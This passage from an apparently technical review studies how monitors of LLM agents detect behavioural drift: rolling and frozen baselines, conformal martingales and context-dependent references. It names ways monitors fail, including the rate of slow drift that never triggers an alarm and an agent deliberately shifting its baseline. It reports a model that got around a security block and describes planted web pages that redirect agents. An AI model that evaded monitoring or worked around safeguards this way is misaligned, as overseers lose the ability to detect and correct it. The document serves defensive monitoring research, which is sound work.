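Pooling can hide a failure in a single episode. If one of 18 agents fails completely and its success rate drops from 80% to zero, the pooled success rate falls by only 0.044, which is less than the 0.05 that the pooled monitor can reliably detect. The same problem arises in sensor networks. *Sequential multi-sensor change-point detection* (2012) explains that pooled statistics include noise from the unaffected sensors, which can cause long detection delays when only a few sensors have changed. It proposes a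 method that accounts for the fraction of sensors likely to be affected. *Multi-Sensor Slope Change Detection* (Cao, Xie and Gebraeel, 2015) extends this approach to gradual changes.

The operator can also monitor each episode separately and respond to the most suspicious one, but the allowed false alarms must then be shared among all the episodes. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 5% for one look at 18 episodes raises the smallest detectable fall in any one of them from 0.24 to about 0.34. With 1,000 episodes, it is about 0.44. Separate monitoring can still find a single agent that has failed completely.

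Pooling can also delay the alarm. If 18 episodes run one after another, the evidence is complete only in the last one, when the other 17 have already finished. Suppose a planted web page makes each of 18 agents send one email to an outsider. The pooled record may reveal the attack and protect later episodes, but only after the first emails have been sent.

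## How can an agent shift the baseline against which it is judged?

The detection limits discussed so far mostly assume that the monitor's definition of normal stays fixed. Some monitors keep revising it, because the agent's work changes and an old baseline soon causes false alarms. Each revision uses data from the agent's own behaviour, so the agent helps set the standard that the monitor applies to it.

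With a rolling reference, this creates a feedback loop:

1. The agent acts.
2. The monitor compares its recent behaviour with the reference.
3. If the difference is too small for an alarm, the monitor accepts the behaviour as normal and adds it to the data behind the reference.
4. The reference moves slightly towards the new behaviour, and the monitor compares the agent's next actions with the moved reference.

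One pass through the loop barely changes the baseline, but after a few hundred passes the monitor may accept behaviour that it would have flagged at the start. This is reference contamination, and it can happen even if the agent has no information that a monitor exists.

### How far the reference lags behind the agent

A common way to update a reference is to move it a fixed fraction of the way towards each new value. Let $x_t$ be the purchasing agent's share of quote requests at step $t$, and $B_t$ the reference after that step. With an update weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

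$$B_t=(1-\alpha)B_{t-1}+\alpha x_t.$$

The monitor raises an alarm if the gap before the update, $g_t=x_t-B_{t-1}$, reaches a level $h$. The update closes a fraction $\alpha$ of this gap and leaves $(1-\alpha)g_t$. If the share then rises by $r$, the next gap is

$$g_{t+1}=(1-\alpha)g_t+r.$$

The gap stops growing when each update removes as much as the agent adds, so that $\alpha g=r$. It therefore settles at

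$$g=\frac{r}{\alpha}.$$

If the reference starts at the agent's initial share, the gap approaches this value from below and never exceeds it.

Suppose $\alpha=0.05$ and the alarm level is 0.10. As the agent learns which suppliers answer, its share of quote requests rises by 0.003 per step. After the first step, the share is 0.203 and the reference moves from 0.20 to 0.20015. The gap is 0.057 after 60 steps and settles at 0.06. After about 183 steps, the share has reached 0.75 and the reference about 0.69, without an alarm. A frozen reference would have raised an alarm after 34 steps, when the share passed 0.30.

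No alarm is the right result here, since the agent has become better at its job. But the monitor would also raise no alarm if the share of orders rose at the same speed from 5% to 40%, which would take about 117 steps, because the gap depends only on how fast the agent changes.

A steady change in behaviour never triggers an alarm, however far it goes, if its rate is at most the alarm level times the update weight, $\alpha h$, which is 0.005 per step here. A sudden jump from 0.20 to 0.75 does trigger one, because the gap of 0.55 exceeds the alarm level of 0.10. But if the monitor keeps updating during the alarm, the gap falls below 0.10 after 34 steps, and the alarm stops even though the agent has not gone back to its old behaviour.

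Some designs compare two moving averages instead of comparing a current value with a reference. *HoloAegis* (2026), a guardrail for LLMs, keeps a fast and a slow exponential average of a conversation's embeddings, vectors that represent its meaning. It issues an alert when the angle between the two averages is large enough. In the purchasing example, replacing the current share with a fast average of weight 0.5 would reduce the settled gap from 0.06 to 0.054. These numbers don't carry over to HoloAegis because it measures an angle, but a slow, steady change of subject would likewise keep its two averages close together.

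The derivation leaves out sampling noise. A monitor has to estimate the share from actions, and an estimate from 40 independent actions has a standard deviation of about 0.06 when the true share is 0.20. The estimate would reach 0.30 by chance in about 9% of windows, so a real monitor with this alarm level would often flag an unchanged agent and sometimes flag the drifting one by luck. Raising the alarm level to avoid this would also raise the speed limit.

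Freezing the reference prevents contamination, but the monitor still has to distinguish a small change from noise, so the 34-step figure is optimistic. On Walker2d, one of Hong's robots, detectors with a fixed baseline had false-alarm rates of 12% to 44%, depending on their settings, when there was almost no drift.

### A simulation of frozen and rolling references

In April 2026, Fernandez published a direct comparison of the two kinds of reference. His simulated agent draws each action at random from six tools: two safe, two "boundary" tools that write or send something, and two risky. Each run lasts 300 steps, with drift starting at step 50, and three monitors track it.

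The first is his frozen monitor with its three-part score. The second uses only the divergence between the agent's tool use in a rolling 30-step window and its own history. The third is a rule checker that looks for two forbidden tools and for delegation chains deeper than ten.

In the tool-drift scenario, the mix of safe, boundary and risky actions moves from 75/20/5 to 15/75/10. The context-drift scenario represents a change in the agent's instructions, and the mix moves to 20/60/20. In the delegation-drift scenario, the mix stays near its starting point while the delegation chains deepen from one level to five. The table shows the results, with an alarm level of 0.20 for the frozen score.

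| | Tool drift | Delegation drift | Context drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen score at the end | 0.217 | 0.389 | 0.213 |
| Step at which it reached 0.20 | 256 | 130 | 258 |
| Delay after the drift began | 206 | 80 | 208 |
| Highest rolling score | 0.388 | 0.227 | 0.334 |
| Rolling score at the end | 0.270 | 0.201 | 0.295 |
| Decline from its highest value | 0.118 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

The rule checker could not have raised any alarms, because the simulated agent had neither of the two forbidden tools and its delegation chains never came near the limit of ten.

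Fernandez bases his case against the rolling reference mainly on tool drift. The rolling score peaked at step 261 and then fell by 0.118 in 38 steps, which he attributes to drifted behaviour entering the agent's history. He expects the score to approach zero over long operation, while the frozen score keeps its reference point. He adds that the rolling monitor could not detect delegation drift because it records only which tools the agent uses.

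The explanation for tool drift is plausible, but the numbers don't show that the frozen monitor was better. Fernandez says contamination pushed the rolling score below the frozen one, but the rolling score finished higher in both scenarios where the tool mix changed.

The two values are on different scales, so comparing them means little. The frozen score adds average risk and delegation depth to the divergence, so it was already about 0.15 over the first 50 steps, before any drift, and had to rise by only 0.05 to reach the alarm level of 0.20. The two scores also seem to cover different periods. The tool shares that Fernandez lists for the last 50 steps of tool drift imply an average risk of 0.45, but he reports 0.35, which is about what the full 300 steps would give. If the frozen score averages over the whole run, early normal actions dilute it, which could account for much of the 206-step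 delay. When the score reached the alarm level, boundary actions had already risen from 20% to about 65% of the agent's actions.

A fair comparison would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate and compare their detection delays. Fernandez gives no alarm level for the rolling monitor and reports no full-length run without drift. The closest substitute is the delegation-drift run, where tool use hardly changed and the rolling score peaked at 0.227. With an alarm level of 0.23, the rolling monitor would have raised no alarm in that run but would have detected both of the other drifts, and its score would still have been above the alarm level at the end of those runs. One run is far too little to set a threshold, but it suggests that the rolling monitor could still detect those drifts at step 300.

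The decline is also weak evidence, because a fluctuating score usually ends below its highest value whether or not the reference has moved. This happened in delegation drift, where the reference had little change in tool use to absorb. All three comparisons come from a single random seed, so some of the 0.118 may also be chance.

When Fernandez repeated the scenarios over 1,000 steps, the frozen score did not reach 0.20 until steps 794, 336 and 802. These runs could have tested his prediction that the rolling score eventually approaches zero, but he reports only their frozen scores. The lag formula suggests that the prediction holds only if the agent settles into its new behaviour. With an exponentially updated reference, the gap stays at $r/\alpha$ for as long as the agent keeps changing at the same speed.

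Two further tests used real software, again without rolling scores. In one, Fernandez ran the frozen monitor inside n8n, a workflow automation tool, and the monitor's score passed 0.30 nine steps after the drift began. In the other, he built an agent with LangGraph, a framework for LLM agents, but used a scripted tool selector instead of a language model. Over six seeds, the frozen score reached 0.20 an average of 126 steps after the drift began.

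Every change in these experiments counts as bad, so a detector that flagged every change would have made no errors. The results therefore can't show how either monitor treats legitimate adaptation such as the purchasing agent's.

### What the non-identifiability theorem covers

Fernandez also offers a theorem about the rule checker. Let $A_0$ be the set of action records acceptable under the terms on which the operator admitted the agent. Let $g$ be a checker that examines actions one at a time and returns 1 if any action breaks a rule and 0 otherwise. The theorem states that no function of $g$'s output can determine whether a record belongs to $A_0$.

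The proof requires two records that both pass every rule, one inside $A_0$ and one outside it. For the purchasing agent, these could be a day when one action in twenty is an order and a day when one in two is, if the owner permits each order but never intended orders to be so frequent. The checker returns 0 for both days, so nothing computed from that output alone can distinguish them. Adding rules of the same kind doesn't help as long as such a pair remains.

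The result therefore holds only if what is acceptable differs from what the rules allow. Fernandez's formal statement requires only that some records are acceptable and some are not, which isn't enough. Suppose the owner accepts anything except orders above £500, and the only rule forbids those orders. Then $g$ identifies the acceptable records perfectly.

The theorem does not apply to rules that count actions over time, or to a rolling detector, which uses the sequence of actions rather than the checker's verdicts. It also does not show that a frozen profile identifies acceptable behaviour. Fernandez proves separately that his score converges to the agent's distance from the stored profile, under assumptions that include gradual drift and a stable distribution. He leaves open the empirical question of how well that profile represents the behaviour the operator meant to allow.

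### Ordinary learning

In the lag example, the reference moved because the agent learned something about its suppliers. Researchers have observed this kind of change in LLM agents. For example, the agents that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested made fewer lookups after gaining experience in their environment. A rolling reference fitted to those agents' actions would have shifted as their behaviour changed, although the experiment did not include such a monitor.

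The agent's context adds a second feedback loop to the one in the monitor. *Agent Drift* (2026) describes how an agent's outputs become its later inputs through conversation history or shared memory, so one needlessly long reply can lead to more. The agent's actions can then change both what it does next and the monitor's baseline. If its replies grow by a few words each time, the baseline for reply length grows with them.

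This process can continue across episodes if the agent keeps its memory. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes gradual drift from accumulated experience that produces no detectable anomaly at any single step. It cites a simulation in which behaviour diverged substantially after about 1,000 interactions, but treats that figure as an order of magnitude because real inputs may vary more or less than simulated ones. The lack of an anomaly at each step fits the lag formula, but comparing later behaviour with the first hundred interactions could still reveal the total change.

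### Learning from blocks and alarms

A monitor can also cause the change it later measures. If it blocks an order and the refusal appears in the agent's context, the agent may act differently from then on. Data-stream researchers use the term performative drift for cases where a model's outputs change the data it later receives. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) points out that ordinary drift detectors can't distinguish this from drift that would have happened anyway, and proposes a detector designed to do so.

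In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured how agents respond to blocked tool calls. Their system checks each call against a formal policy before it runs. In one condition, a blocked agent learns only that the call did not run. In the other, it also receives the rule it broke and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm an exchange. They tested five Qwen models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on simulated customer-service tasks, with 278 episodes per model in each condition.

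When refusals included an explanation, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. The number of blocked actions that an agent later carried out after meeting the missing requirement rose from 34 to 48 (from 5.5% to 9.1% of the distinct actions blocked). One 2-billion-parameter model tried each forbidden action about 1.9 times on average with a bare refusal and about 1.4 times with an explanation.

An operator would want most of this learning. A purchasing agent that begins to ask for confirmation before each order has changed its action frequencies because the safeguard worked. A frozen baseline might flag the extra confirmations, while a rolling one would come to treat them as normal. The improvement was limited, as more than 90% of blocked actions were never completed properly even with explanations. The refusal was visible in both conditions, so the comparison measures the effect of the explanation,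 not of the block itself.

Agents don't always learn from having a call blocked. *MENTOR* (2026) tests a system that suggests a permitted call after each refusal. The paper reports that agents without these suggestions may repeat the blocked call, or try other forbidden ones, until they run out of steps. Explanations from another model did not reliably prevent this, partly because that model had no record of the calls it had already blocked and so repeated the same explanation.

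Even an agent that learns nothing can shift the baseline by retrying failed calls, if the baseline includes attempted calls. For example, an agent that retries a blocked order forty times makes frequent ordering look normal, even though it has bought nothing. Building the baseline only from completed calls avoids this, but it discards the failed retries, which are the clearest sign that the agent is stuck.

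A visible notice can also change an agent's behaviour before anything is blocked. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had working access to a server and the harmless task of checking its free disk space, but the server displayed a notice telling agents to stay out. A control condition hid the notice to isolate its effect. Agents running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, stopped even when their instructions claimed that the owner had authorised the check, because they gave the notice more authority.

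An agent's response to a block can also be harmful. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a long-running model in limited internal use that met a security block, changed its approach to get around it, and wrote openly that this was its purpose. So agents have learned from blocks both to follow the rule and to get around it. The safeguard in OpenAI's case was a scanner that checked individual actions, so the incident doesn't show an agent shifting a behavioural baseline.

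### Deliberate influence

An agent that deliberately shifted its baseline would choose its actions partly for their effect on the monitor. It might change more slowly than its task requires so that the baseline can keep up. Its action log could look just like that of an agent that happens to learn slowly, and the lag formula would not distinguish the two because it includes only the speed of the change and the monitor's settings.

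Security researchers have long known that an adversary who can influence the data a detector learns from may be able to make the detector less sensitive. The adversaries in that work are people or the programs they write. To do this deliberately, an LLM agent would have to infer that a monitor exists and updates itself, estimate roughly how fast it updates, and keep to a plan over many steps. Alternatively, training could reward behaviour that avoids alarms, without the agent explicitly planning it in any episode.

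Fernandez acknowledges that an agent that minimised his score while drifting might evade even the frozen monitor, but he didn't test one. One expert interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues thought that a sufficiently advanced future AI could blend into normal behaviour. Such an AI would keep its actions within the existing profile, rather than shift the baseline so that the monitor accepts actions the profile used to exclude.

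Several searches found no experiment in which an LLM agent deliberately moved a monitor's baseline, but they were not exhaustive and one may exist. In OpenAI's incident, a model recognised a safeguard and worked around it within one task, which makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that an agent could do the same to a baseline.

An experiment could separate deliberate influence from the other causes by varying what the agent knows. All agents would receive the same task, which they could finish faster by doing more of something the monitor flags. One group would see no sign of the monitor, a second would see its alarms, and a third would see the alarms and a description of how the monitor updates its reference. If only the third group slowed its changes to stay below the rate the monitor tolerates, ordinary learning and reactions to alarms could not fully explain the difference.

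## Should the baseline be frozen, updated or made to depend on context?

If the baseline is frozen before monitoring begins, the agent cannot shift it, either through ordinary learning or on purpose. But the agent may have good reason to change its behaviour, and a frozen baseline does not account for that.

The designs differ in how they define normal behaviour. A frozen reference defines it as the agent's behaviour during a chosen past period. A slow rise in orders therefore stays visible however long it takes, but the monitor also keeps flagging lasting improvements, such as the purchasing agent's habit of writing to the suppliers that answer. A rolling reference uses the agent's recent behaviour instead, so alarms about useful and harmful changes fade equally fast. Fernandez's simulations did not settle which design detects harmful drift better, and Shavit's per-session and cross-session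 profiles were about equally weak at detecting gradual drift.

An operator can also make the baseline depend on context by comparing the agent's behaviour with how an acceptable agent would act on the same facts. This comparison is closest to what the operator wants to know, but this kind of baseline is the hardest to build.

### The case for updating

The practical argument for updating the baseline is that a frozen one goes out of date. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns in its guidance page *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It advises operators to collect two to four weeks of data on each agent and then keep re-estimating the baseline, using weekly windows for agents still under active development and windows of a month or longer for stable ones.

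This is plausible for an agent whose workload changes with its customers. But the page gives no test results for its advice, and its time scale is weeks. A purchasing agent that learns and finishes its work in one afternoon does both within a single window. AWS also wants monitors to catch slow trends, such as a gradual rise in how often an agent hands cases to a person. If the rise takes a year, a weekly reference makes it harder to detect, because last week's data already include nearly all of it.

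*Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) describes a monitor that rescales each metric by its recent mean and spread, then combines the metrics into five scores for capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and cost. The monitor keeps a moving average of each score, which moves a quarter of the way towards each new value, and raises an alarm if the score strays too far from that average. A joint test measures the Mahalanobis distance of all five scores together.

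| Monitor | Mean delay in simulated goal drift | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits on each metric | 12.3 s | 4.5% |
| Moving averages only | 9.8 s | 2.8% |
| Joint test only | 10.1 s | 3.1% |
| Moving averages and joint test | 5.6 s | 0.9% |

These are averages over ten simulated runs, and Shukla does not state whether the false-positive rate counts events or whole runs. The text gives a saving of 2.3 to 3.9 seconds over fixed limits across all types of anomaly, which does not fit the 6.7 seconds in the table. Shukla also had 8,400 events from a real office assistant, with anomalies marked by two people, but reports no separate results for these events.

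More importantly, all the simulated anomalies were bad: goal drift, safety violations, drops in user trust and cost spikes. The main reason to update a baseline is to let it accept legitimate change, and the experiment included none. The experiment also leaves out how long an alarm lasts. At the default setting, the moving average absorbs about 94% of a lasting jump within ten steps.

### Betting that behaviour has changed

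Whichever baseline the operator chooses, the monitor needs a rule for how much departure from it is too much. One rule from statistics, the conformal test martingale, has an unusually strong guarantee. It treats monitoring as a series of bets that the data have changed. *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales* (Shaer, Bar and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version.

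1. The monitor gives each new observation a score $X_t$, such as the size of an order or the surprise of an action.
2. It ranks this score within the pool of all scores so far, the new one included, and turns the rank into a p-value:

$$p_t=\frac{\#\{\text{lower scores}\}+U_t\,\#\{\text{equal scores}\}}{\#\{\text{all scores}\}},$$

where $U_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. A score higher than nearly all the others gets a p-value close to 1.

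3. The monitor starts with a wealth of $S_0=1$ and bets on whether the next p-value will be above or below one half:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}\big[1+\eta_t\,(p_t-\tfrac12)\big].$$

The stake $\eta_t$ lies between −2 and 2, and the monitor must choose it before it sees $p_t$.

4. It raises an alarm when the wealth reaches $1/\alpha$.

If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to take any rank. The p-values are then independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no betting strategy has a positive expected gain. The wealth is a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its present value. By Ville's inequality (1939), the probability that the wealth ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For a false-alarm rate of 5% per run, the alarm level is therefore 20. With a stake of 1, a p-value of 0.9 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, so nine in a row are enough to raise the alarm.

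The 5% risk covers the whole run, however long it lasts and however often the operator checks. But the guarantee requires exchangeability, this time of individual scores rather than whole episodes, so the order of the scores must not matter.

An agent that learns breaks the condition even when it does nothing wrong, because the order of its actions matters. The purchasing agent makes most of its lookups early and most of its quote requests late, and shuffling its log would remove this sign of learning.

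To see what the martingale would do, let the score be 1 for a quote request and 0 for any other action. If quote requests make up a share $q$ of the pool and a share $s$ of the agent's current actions, the average p-value is

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12(s-q).$$

Suppose 20% of the 50 opening actions in the pool are quote requests, and the share then jumps to 75% among new actions. The average p-value rises to 0.775, and a monitor that held its stake at 1 would typically reach a wealth of 20 after about 16 actions. The 5% limit does not cover this alarm because the stream did change, but the workshop's owner wanted the parts and would still consider it a false alarm.

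### Contaminated pools and fixed reference sets

The standard version adds every new score to the pool, so the monitor soon ranks new scores against a pool that includes the changed behaviour. In the example, 50 actions after the jump, quote requests make up 47.5% of the pool and the average p-value has fallen from 0.775 to 0.64. After 150 actions, the average is 0.57. Shaer and colleagues show the same decline in a simulation with a change at step 300, where the p-values jump and then fall back towards 0.5 as the pool fills with new data.

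Kuang and Xia (2026) point out in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* that the dilution is worst when the change comes early. With only 10 opening actions in the pool instead of 50, the average p-value would be down to 0.55 after 50 changed actions. If the data are bad from the start, there is no contrast to detect. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a harmful shift present from the first observation, and the martingales did not grow at all. An agent that reads a malicious instruction in its first minute could go undetected in the same way, because its log would be consistent throughout.

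An obvious remedy is to rank new scores only against a fixed reference set. Done naively, this destroys the guarantee. If the reference set happens to contain unusually low scores, every later score looks a little high, and the monitor wins money by betting on the accident. Shaer and colleagues therefore charge each bet a penalty:

$$S_t=S_{t-1}\big[1+\eta_t(\hat p_t-\tfrac12)-|\eta_t|\,\epsilon_n\big],\qquad \epsilon_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

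Here $\hat p_t$ is the rank within the fixed set of $n$ scores. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the distribution of those scores differs from the true distribution by at most $\epsilon_n$. Wealth grows steadily only if the average p-value differs from one half by more than the penalty.

With $\delta=0.05$ and a reference set of 50 actions, the penalty is 0.19. A monitor that watches quote requests would still detect the useful learner, whose average p-value is 0.275 above one half, but one that watches orders would miss the agent that raises its orders from 5% to 40% of its actions, because that change moves the average p-value by only 0.175. A reference set of 1,000 scores reduces the penalty to 0.04. In experiments by Shaer and colleagues, the method outperformed standard martingales once the reference set was reasonably large, for example more than 500 scores. An agent's opening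 actions are too few for this, so the reference set has to come from earlier episodes.

The 5% guarantee also holds only if the reference set is not one of the unlucky ones. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the overall probability of ever raising a false alarm can therefore be as high as 9.75%.

Kuang and Xia avoid the penalty. Their calculation gives the exact probability of each rank for the next score, given the ranks so far. The $n$ reference scores divide the scale into $n+1$ gaps. If $N_j$ of the first $t-1$ new scores have fallen into gap $j$, the next one falls there with probability

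$$\frac{1+N_j}{n+t}.$$

If several scores have already fallen in a gap, the gap is probably wide, so more scores will probably fall in it. A monitor that bets against these probabilities keeps its overall false-alarm rate at or below $\alpha$. It can also bet on the spread of the scores, which can reveal the alternating order sizes that ADWIN would miss.

Even so, a small reference set limits what any such method can detect. When the change is present from the first new score, the expected payoff per bet shrinks roughly in proportion to $(n+1)/(n+t)$. With 50 reference scores, it has roughly halved by the 51st new one. A long run of high ranks could mean either that the agent changed or that the 50 reference scores were unrepresentative, and the monitor can't distinguish between the two. Kuang and Xia prove that, for a reference set of a given size, there is an upper bound on the detection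 rate of every method that makes no assumption about the distribution.

None of these repairs stops the detector from treating learning as anomalous. They assume that acceptable new scores are independent draws from the same distribution as the reference set, so with a fixed reference set, an agent that is learning something useful looks anomalous for longer. Scoring whole episodes would again make learning part of the reference, but a martingale that bets once per episode could raise an alarm only after the episode ends.

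### Changes that come late

A long quiet period causes a different delay. During normal operation the monitor's bets lose a little on average, through the penalty and through wrong guesses. After a change, the monitor has to win back those losses before its wealth can approach the alarm level. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that for standard martingales the delay can grow in proportion to the length of the quiet period. In one of their examples, the delay after a long quiet period almost certainly exceeds 9% of that period's length, so a change after 10,000 observations would take at least roughly 900 more to detect.

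Fixed reference sets don't solve this. Liu, Prinster and Orabona tested the penalised method of Shaer and colleagues on simulated scores that rise by one standard deviation (*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, preprint, October 2026). The method's median detection delay was 24 observations when the scores rose at the start and 216 when they rose after 4,000 normal observations.

Liu and colleagues divide the initial wealth among many bettors, each of whom holds cash until a different starting time, so the bettor that starts just after the change has lost nothing. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the shares add up to one unit of wealth. The median delay grew by only about two to four observations each time the quiet period became 2.7 times as long. In a test on photographs that became corrupted after 8,000 clean ones, the new method needed 51 images to detect the change,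 compared with 245 for the penalised method. Liu and colleagues also prove that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm must stay below a fixed limit, the delay must grow at least with the logarithm of the quiet period.

For a single 200-action episode, early contamination is the more pressing problem. Late changes matter to an operator who runs one monitor across months of episodes. Liu and colleagues' theory covers a switch to one new distribution that then stays fixed, but an agent that keeps learning has no such distribution to settle into. The theory also does not cover gradual or recurring changes, although their experiments include gradual drift.

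### Adapting to some shifts and testing for others

All these martingales raise an alarm at any large enough change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces a monitor that adjusts to some changes and raises an alarm only for others. It tracks a model that predicts an outcome $Y$ from an input $X$. The paper's example is a hospital system that predicts sepsis risk from a patient's age.

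If the hospital begins to see more young adults, the inputs shift, but the model already predicts well for this group, so no alarm is needed. If the patients become much older than any in the training data, the model's predictions may fail. If a new microbe causes especially severe illness in children, the relation between age and risk changes, and the model's predictions become wrong for patients it used to predict well.

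*WATCH* runs two martingales side by side. One looks only at the inputs. When it signals a shift, the monitor stops adding data to its reference set and trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones. The classifier yields an estimate of the density ratio,

$$w(x)=\frac{g(x)}{f(x)},$$

where $f$ is the old distribution of inputs and $g$ the new one. The main martingale then ranks new prediction errors against the old ones, with each old error weighted by $w(x)$. If young adults are now three times as common, an old error on a young adult counts three times as much. When the weighted errors still look wrong, *WATCH* raises the alarm. The input martingale helps with the diagnosis: if it also signalled, the inputs have probably moved too far, and if it stayed quiet, the relation between $X$ and $Y$ has probably changed.

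In a test on medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues shifted the inputs after the first 500 of 3,000 observations in a way that did not hurt the predictions. Averaged over 200 runs, the standard martingale crossed its alarm level, but the weighted one did not. When they instead changed the relation between inputs and outcomes, the weighted martingale needed about 116 observations to detect the change, while a method that tracked the model's error rate directly needed 537.

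A shift counts as acceptable rather than harmful only under the assumptions that the relation between $X$ and $Y$ is unchanged and the estimated density ratio is right. For the weighted p-values to be independent, each new observation may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues added this condition in a correction, after they found a counterexample to their original theorem.

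An agent's actions can easily depend on the order of earlier events. Suppose a supplier ignored one email and answered another. The purchasing agent will probably write to that supplier again if the answered email was the more recent one, but may try another supplier if it was the earlier one.

It is also unclear what $X$ and $Y$ should be for an agent. If $X$ leaves out the context, useful learning counts as real drift, and *WATCH* would treat it as it treats the new microbe. If $X$ includes the entire context, learning counts as a shift in inputs, but so does a malicious instruction on a web page.

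### How much context should the reference include?

Choosing $X$ is a problem for any reference that depends on context. With too little context, learning looks anomalous because the reference doesn't reflect that the agent now knows which suppliers answer. Adding context makes useful learning look more normal, but beyond a certain point it makes all other behaviour look more normal too.

At the extreme, the baseline is the agent's own policy given the full context, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s,C)$. Suppose a planted web page tells automated buyers to switch suppliers, and the agent, after reading it, gives the switch a probability of 95%. The switch's surprise is then $-\log_2 0.95$, or about 0.07 bits, which is close to the minimum of zero, so the switch looks normal.

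The same holds for every action the agent samples. A monitor can rank the possible actions in any order and convert the chosen one into a p-value, using the policy's own probabilities as the reference. Because the agent drew the action from those same probabilities, the p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1 in every episode, including the harmful ones. A martingale with an alarm level of 20 therefore raises an alarm in at most 5% of harmful episodes, the same limit as for harmless ones. The monitor could still detect that someone had altered an action on its way to the tool or swapped the model, but it has no power to detect the original model acting on a bad context.

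A useful baseline has to depend on some of the context and ignore the rest. *MI9* (2025), a framework for governing agents while they run, proposes a "goal-aware baseline comparison" to separate beneficial learning from possible compromise. It compares recent behaviour, such as response times and resource use, with an established baseline. A new agent's first baseline can come from agents with similar objectives. Knowing the goal helps if the owner switches the agent from ordering bolts to ordering paint. But the goal alone doesn't distinguish the two bolt episodes, where one agent responded to a real price rise and the other to a planted line, because both agents had the same goal.

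The difference was the price, which the monitor could look up itself. Suppose that in accepted past episodes the agent changed suppliers 60% of the time when the usual supplier's price had risen and 2% of the time when it had not. The reference is then the probability of a switch given the verified price. Switching has a surprise of 0.7 bits after the real rise and 5.6 bits after the planted line, when the price had not changed.

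The result changes if the reference depends on the agent's own account of the situation. In both episodes, the agent might write in its notes that the usual supplier is no longer a good choice. A reference that uses those notes would treat both switches as normal, because the planted line changed the notes along with the action. This can happen even if the agent isn't lying, since it may believe what it read. The facts therefore have to come from a source that neither the agent nor the web pages it reads can change, such as the owner's original order, the approved supplier list, the mail server's record of replies, or a price that the monitor fetches directly from the supplier.

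Some facts are hard to verify, and the list of verified facts will omit some good reasons for an agent to change its behaviour. If the usual supplier replies that bolts are out of stock until March, a reference based only on price will flag the agent's switch to another supplier. Adding more facts reduces these alarms but leaves less calibration data for each combination of facts. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 situations, and a few hundred past episodes would leave most of them with no data. The operator can merge similar situations or fit a model across them, but either way must judge which differences matter.

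### An anchor, a short-term reference and authorised updates

A monitor can keep both a frozen anchor, built from accepted episodes, and a short-term reference that follows recent behaviour. Measuring how far the agent's current behaviour is from each reference gives more information than using either distance alone.

| Distance from the anchor | Distance from the short-term reference | Likely explanation |
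|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | The agent behaves as it did before |
| Large | Large | Behaviour has just changed abruptly |
| Large | Small | Behaviour drifted slowly, or changed some time ago and stayed there |
| Small | Large | The agent has returned to old behaviour, perhaps because its context lost what it had learned |

The change described in each row can be harmless or harmful, but different changes call for different responses. An abrupt change may justify holding the next order, while a slow drift requires someone to review a longer stretch of the log.

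The most detailed proposal of this kind is *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026). It is an Internet-Draft, a working document in the format of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is not a standard, is marked as work in progress, and expires on 17 October 2026. Its rules still need testing on real agents.

Under the draft, a monitor keeps a rolling 24-hour baseline and a 90-day reference, and scores new behaviour against both. A wide gap between the two is also grounds for an alarm, because an adversary may have been shifting the short-term baseline gradually. The monitor also compares each agent with a group of agents in the same role. This helps if one agent starts to misbehave, but less if the whole group reads the same malicious page.

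The system that runs the agent has to sign a record of every deployment change, such as new code or a new model version. If behaviour shifts abruptly without a signed record beforehand, the monitor raises an alarm. These records separate announced software changes from unannounced ones, but they would not mark the moment when the purchasing agent works out who answers its email, because nobody deployed anything.

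The time scales are also a problem, because a 200-action episode may fit well within the 24-hour baseline. To protect against drift within an episode, the short-term reference would have to cover, say, the last 40 actions, and the anchor would have to describe how whole episodes normally unfold, including the usual learning. If the 90-day window moves forward with the calendar, drift spread over a year will shift it too, so the operator needs at least one copy that stays fixed. Sharif also acknowledges that the framework cannot detect an agent that is malicious from the beginning and always stays within its baseline.

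With an anchor in place, the remaining decision is when to replace it. A rolling reference updates whenever no alarm goes off, so behaviour that raises no alarm counts as approved. Under an authorised-update rule, the anchor changes only after someone responsible for the agent accepts a specific change, such as a new kind of order, a new tool, a new model version, or a learned habit that a reviewer found acceptable. The short-term reference can keep moving in the meantime without affecting the anchor.

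The new anchor should come from episodes that a reviewer has checked, rather than from whatever the agent has done since the alarm. The reviewer also has to specify the circumstances in which the change is acceptable. For example, if the reviewer approves buying from a second firm while the usual supplier's price is high, the baseline should not treat those purchases as normal once that price falls.

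This rule takes staff time, and the monitor keeps flagging a useful change until the review takes place. An operator under pressure may approve updates just to stop the alarms. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), who reviewed 240 testing practices in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, explain that operators can't avoid the work by never updating, because an agent that keeps a memory changes from one week to the next, even if nobody has declared a change, and evidence about it goes out of date. They list re-baselining among the checks that must continue in service, and propose that remaining uncertainty have a defined expiry condition and an assigned owner. The workshop could similarly give its anchor an expiry date, after which someone has to renew or replace it.

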